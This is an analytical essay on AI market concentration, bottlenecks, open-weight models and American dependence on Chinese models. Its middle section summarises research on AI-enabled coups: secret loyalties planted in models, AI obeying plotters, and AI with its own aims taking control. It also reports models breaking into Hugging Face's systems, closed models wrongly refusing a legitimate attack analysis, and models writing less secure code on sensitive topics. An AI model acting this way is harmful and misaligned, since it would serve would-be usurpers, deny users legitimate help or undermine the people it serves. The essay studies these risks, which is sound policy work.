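| Period | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The index fell because OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. That drop alone lowered the index by 3,069 points, and the growth of other firms added some of those points back. DeepSeek's share grew from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The four largest firms still had 81 percent of the market in early 2026, down from about 95 percent.

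Du's data are too weak to support the conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. Du had no sales figures and estimated the shares from proxies. Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025 and OpenAI 27 percent, so those two firms alone contribute 2,329 points to a concentration index based on spending, more than Du finds for the whole market in either 2025 or 2026. The choice between counting tokens and counting money matters even more. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, Anthropic handled 30 percent of the tokens and received 65 percent of the spending, which adds 900 points to an index based on tokens and 4,225 to one based on spending.

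Du also calls a score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. American competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, so by their standard the market is still highly concentrated.

### Bottlenecks

A market can have a fairly low concentration index and still contain a bottleneck, an input that others need and only one or a few suppliers can provide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have roughly two-thirds of the cloud market. Even if Amazon held half of their combined share and many small firms split the rest of the market, the cloud would score only about 1,700, less than Du's figure for models. Yet computing suppliers can be harder to switch than models. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of the computing contracts that Tully found in its filing, while a customer can sometimes change models by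 editing one line of code.

A supplier's power over a customer also depends on timing. Let u be what each month without the input costs the customer, R the months it needs to find a replacement, and S the months it can carry on with what it already has. A cutoff then costs

u × (R − S),

or nothing if S is longer than R. Windsurf had an S of five days when Anthropic cut its access to Claude. A company that owns its chips has an S of several years, because installed chips go on working if Nvidia stops selling, although a developer that constantly needs more computing would feel the loss much sooner. Nvidia's share of AI chips, which 2023 estimates put at 80 percent or more, gives its market an index of at least 6,400. Yet a cloud company with a far smaller share can stop a customer's work the same day.

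Governments use bottlenecks too. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the United States and its allies still controlled the key chokepoints in AI. It said China could not make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it wanted, so it depended partly on foreign cloud computing.

A firm that controls a bottleneck gains power over its customers, but governments also want a say in how it uses that power. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and took him back 11 days later. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the board acknowledged hearing from senior American officials before it reversed its decision. President Trump later told CNBC that he had very much wanted Huang back.

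Suppliers also own parts of the laboratories that buy from them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of it. The following month, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. So Microsoft has a financial interest in two rival laboratories and sells computing to both. The index doesn't reflect these ties, because it is calculated as if OpenAI and Anthropic were unrelated firms.

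Suppose an investor owns a fraction a of one laboratory and b of another, and the second takes business worth π in profit from the first. The investor gains

(b − a) × π.

An investor with equal stakes in two laboratories gains nothing when one wins customers from the other, and it loses on both if they cut prices to compete. Minority investors don't usually set prices, so this shows that the investor has less interest in competition but doesn't prove harm. The same investments paid for some of Anthropic's growth, which helped end OpenAI's dominance. They made sales less concentrated but tied another laboratory to the same few suppliers.

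### Fewer people who can refuse

Rulers and plotters have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could do much of these people's work and so remove this check on power.

If a plan needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability f, everyone cooperates with probability

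(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is only 12 percent. If AI replaces 15 of them, that chance rises to 59 percent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, when in practice people watch what their colleagues do. But a leader who needs only five helpers can also choose the most loyal ones.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey that one person. Someone inside a laboratory could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helps to train. A small group could keep exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to search for secret loyalties, and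 several institutions to have access to the most powerful abilities.

Their argument holds only if AI can do the work of the people whose refusal could stop a coup, obeys the plotters, and can't be stopped by anyone else's AI. Physical force is the obvious difficulty, because until robots can hold the airport and the television station, the plotters will need soldiers, who can refuse. That is a good reason to think the danger is some way off, though surveillance and hacking need far fewer people on the spot.

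It is also uncertain whether AI would obey people trying to seize power. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than an army, because every copy would refuse. But whoever controls the training could change every copy at once, far faster than anyone could retrain an army. A group that used AI to overthrow a government would also have to trust it with weapons and communications, with few people left to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, the group might end up giving it control of the country. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would create a danger of AI takeover as well as of a coup.

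Some people argue that concentrated power is necessary because, if advanced AI lets small groups make weapons of mass destruction, someone must be strong enough to stop them. This supports having an authority that can enforce limits on dangerous AI, but that authority does not need exclusive use of the best models or exemption from courts and elections.

No AI-enabled coup has tested this argument, but it concerns a political risk that market shares don't measure. When several laboratories have similar models, it is harder for any one group to keep decisive abilities to itself. A single joint project would remove that protection, along with the scrutiny that rivals provide. Even a market with many rivals offers little protection if one government can compel all of them, which is why Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms matters beyond the contract itself.

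### Who can cut users off, inspect the system and replace the provider

The same three questions can be put to every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can cut users off | Who can inspect the system | Who can replace the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models from competing companies | The developer, its cloud supplier and their governments | The developer and anyone it admits | Each customer, at the cost of switching |
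| Open weights on the user's own machines | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded | Anyone with the hardware, though usually not the training data | The user, if someone publishes a comparable model |
| Open weights through a host | The host and its government | Anyone with the hardware, though not the host's own systems | Each customer, by moving to another host |
| A regulated monopoly | The provider, for reasons the regulator accepts | The provider and the regulator | The legislature or regulator |
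| A public option | The agency that runs it and the legislature that pays for it | Anyone, if the state publishes as much as Apertus's developers did | Each user, by going to a private company |
| A single joint project | The member governments | Auditors whom the members appoint | Nobody, until someone builds another |

Users can lose access without anyone deciding to cut them off. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack. Cybersecurity Dive, citing an alliance founded by Hugging Face and 36 other companies, reports that closed models refused to help because they misclassified the attack data as part of an attack Hugging Face was planning. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own servers, answered its questions. The alliance has an interest in promoting this account, but it is a clear case of a safeguard blocking a legitimate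 user at a bad time.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer stop anyone, including an army, from using the model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek's model, and another military project that wanted models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A developer can't see what its model does on such a network, let alone object. Open release therefore weakens a group that wants exclusive abilities, but it also removes a party that might have refused to help.

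People with the weights can test a model as often as they like, but they may still miss a secret loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. The training data and records would help, but most open-weight developers don't publish them. A regulator with legal powers could demand them from a closed developer, so a closed model under strict supervision might be easier to check than an open-weight one from abroad.

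### Whether published weights are enough

Publishing models could reduce concentration, but Narechania and Sitaraman call it an imperfect substitute for other competition. Open models, like all others, depend on chips and cloud services, and they argue that the companies supplying these can use their position to defeat open rivals. A cloud company can favour its own model, build it into its office software, or copy what others have given away. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

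They add that a dominant company can use openness to become stronger. Google gave away Android, which attracted developers to its system, yet phone users must still choose between Google and Apple. Meta published PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, and can now easily adopt what academics build with it.

Their other examples are less convincing. Linux never displaced Windows on desktops, as they point out, but it runs most of the world's servers, and Android is built on it. They also warned in 2024 that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones tied to large companies' other products. By late 2026 open models trailed by only a few months and handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter, though they received only about a quarter of the spending.

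A related objection is that publishing a model's weights lets more people use the model but doesn't give them the ability to train its successor. For that, a company would also need the data, methods, experts and a great many chips. If the few developers that publish strong models stopped, everyone else would be left with copies that slowly went out of date.

But openness can spread some of the ability to train, particularly when developers also publish their methods. The News reports that *Two Loops*, a paper the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress in March 2026, found that China's open ecosystem let its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite having much less computing power. A laboratory that can start from a rival's published model doesn't have to repeat all of the rival's work. It still needs enough chips to improve on that model, so openness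 helps the tenth-best laboratory more than it helps a university or a small country.

Even a user who could never train a model benefits from having a free copy of one. Du describes open reasoning models as implicit price ceilings, which restrain a closed developer as a public option of equal quality would. They restrain even a monopolist, and on more than price, because a customer that could run an adequate model itself would be less vulnerable to unreasonable terms or threats to cut it off.

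The most a closed model's developer can charge rises if the free model stops improving. Suppose open releases stop when a closed model is worth $5 a month more to a customer than the best open one, and the closed model then gains another $1 of value each month. After a year, its developer can charge $17 a month more than the open model costs. Open models therefore protect customers well while new ones keep being released, and for a limited time afterwards. They do almost nothing to weaken Nvidia's position, because customers still need chips to run them.

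### American companies on Chinese models

Most of the strongest openly released models are Chinese, so open release reduces one kind of dependence but may create another. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published a joint report on this on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

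The committees examined three companies:

- **Airbnb** runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding application Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot.

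According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones.

#### What a downloaded model leaves a company depending on

Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. The committees accept that American servers greatly reduce the risk of sending customers' data to China. Alibaba can't switch the models off, raise their price or slow them down. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model, part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. In the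 formula for a cutoff, R is at most six months and S has no fixed limit, so losing its Chinese supplier would not interrupt DoorDash's service.

A company that rents a closed American model is more exposed to export controls than one that runs a downloaded model. When such controls made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 in June, its customers had to find an alternative, but a company running a downloaded Qwen model would not have been affected.

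Dependence on the next version is more serious. The committees point out that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that had built its products around Chinese models would then have to pay, switch or fall behind. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues, partly for this reason, that wide adoption gives the Communist Party leverage. The leverage is real, but it takes effect slowly and would be much weaker if there were a good non-Chinese alternative.

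Chinese developers also depend to some extent on American models. The committees cite an American government advisory which concluded that six leading Chinese developers had collected answers from American models on an industrial scale to train their own. If those developers still need American models to keep up, better protection of closed models could slow the development of open Chinese ones, which would affect American companies that rely on free Chinese weights.

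Running a model at home doesn't remove whatever its developer trained into it. Bot Mutiny mentions independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects. This flaw may not be deliberate, and American models have faults too, but it is hard to catch with ordinary tests. The problem is worse when buyers don't know which model they are using. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it contained a Moonshot model only after an outside developer recognised it.

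The comparison with Huawei fits the risk of a cutoff poorly and the risk of hidden faults better. Models are in one way worse than telephone equipment, because anyone can copy, rename and alter them, while an installed radio stays in place.

The committees also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacks are evidence about misuse of open weights, not about dependence, because the attacker could have downloaded the model whether or not Airbnb used a Chinese one.

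#### The remedies

The report's 12 recommendations include an American initiative to build open-weight models and a standard for recording where a model came from. Companies would supply an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The government would test Chinese models systematically. It would also bar them from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure such as power and water.

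The bill of materials is the easiest to defend because it forbids nothing, and Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's model from it. The Trump administration has discussed a more limited measure that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Banning Chinese AI in sensitive places makes sense where a hidden fault could do great harm and the operator can afford an alternative. A broad ban would reduce dependence on China but concentrate domestic sales, because many companies would have to buy from a few closed American developers at much higher prices. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies oppose broad restrictions.

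Much therefore depends on whether there are good American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks the United States has not competed seriously in low-cost open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill to promote American open models that was moving through Congress in September. A good American open-weight model would add a supplier, make it easier to stop using Chinese models and continue to limit the prices that closed developers can charge. But a firm would still have to train that model, and it would have to earn back the cost of something it gives away.

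An article in Just Security proposes that the government set the same safety standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. Companies could adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal contracts could later make them binding. The article predicts that every current Chinese model would fail by a wide margin, so the immediate effect might be close to a ban on those models. But a Chinese developer could regain access to the market by making a safer model, and an American company could not meet the standards just by rebranding another developer's model.
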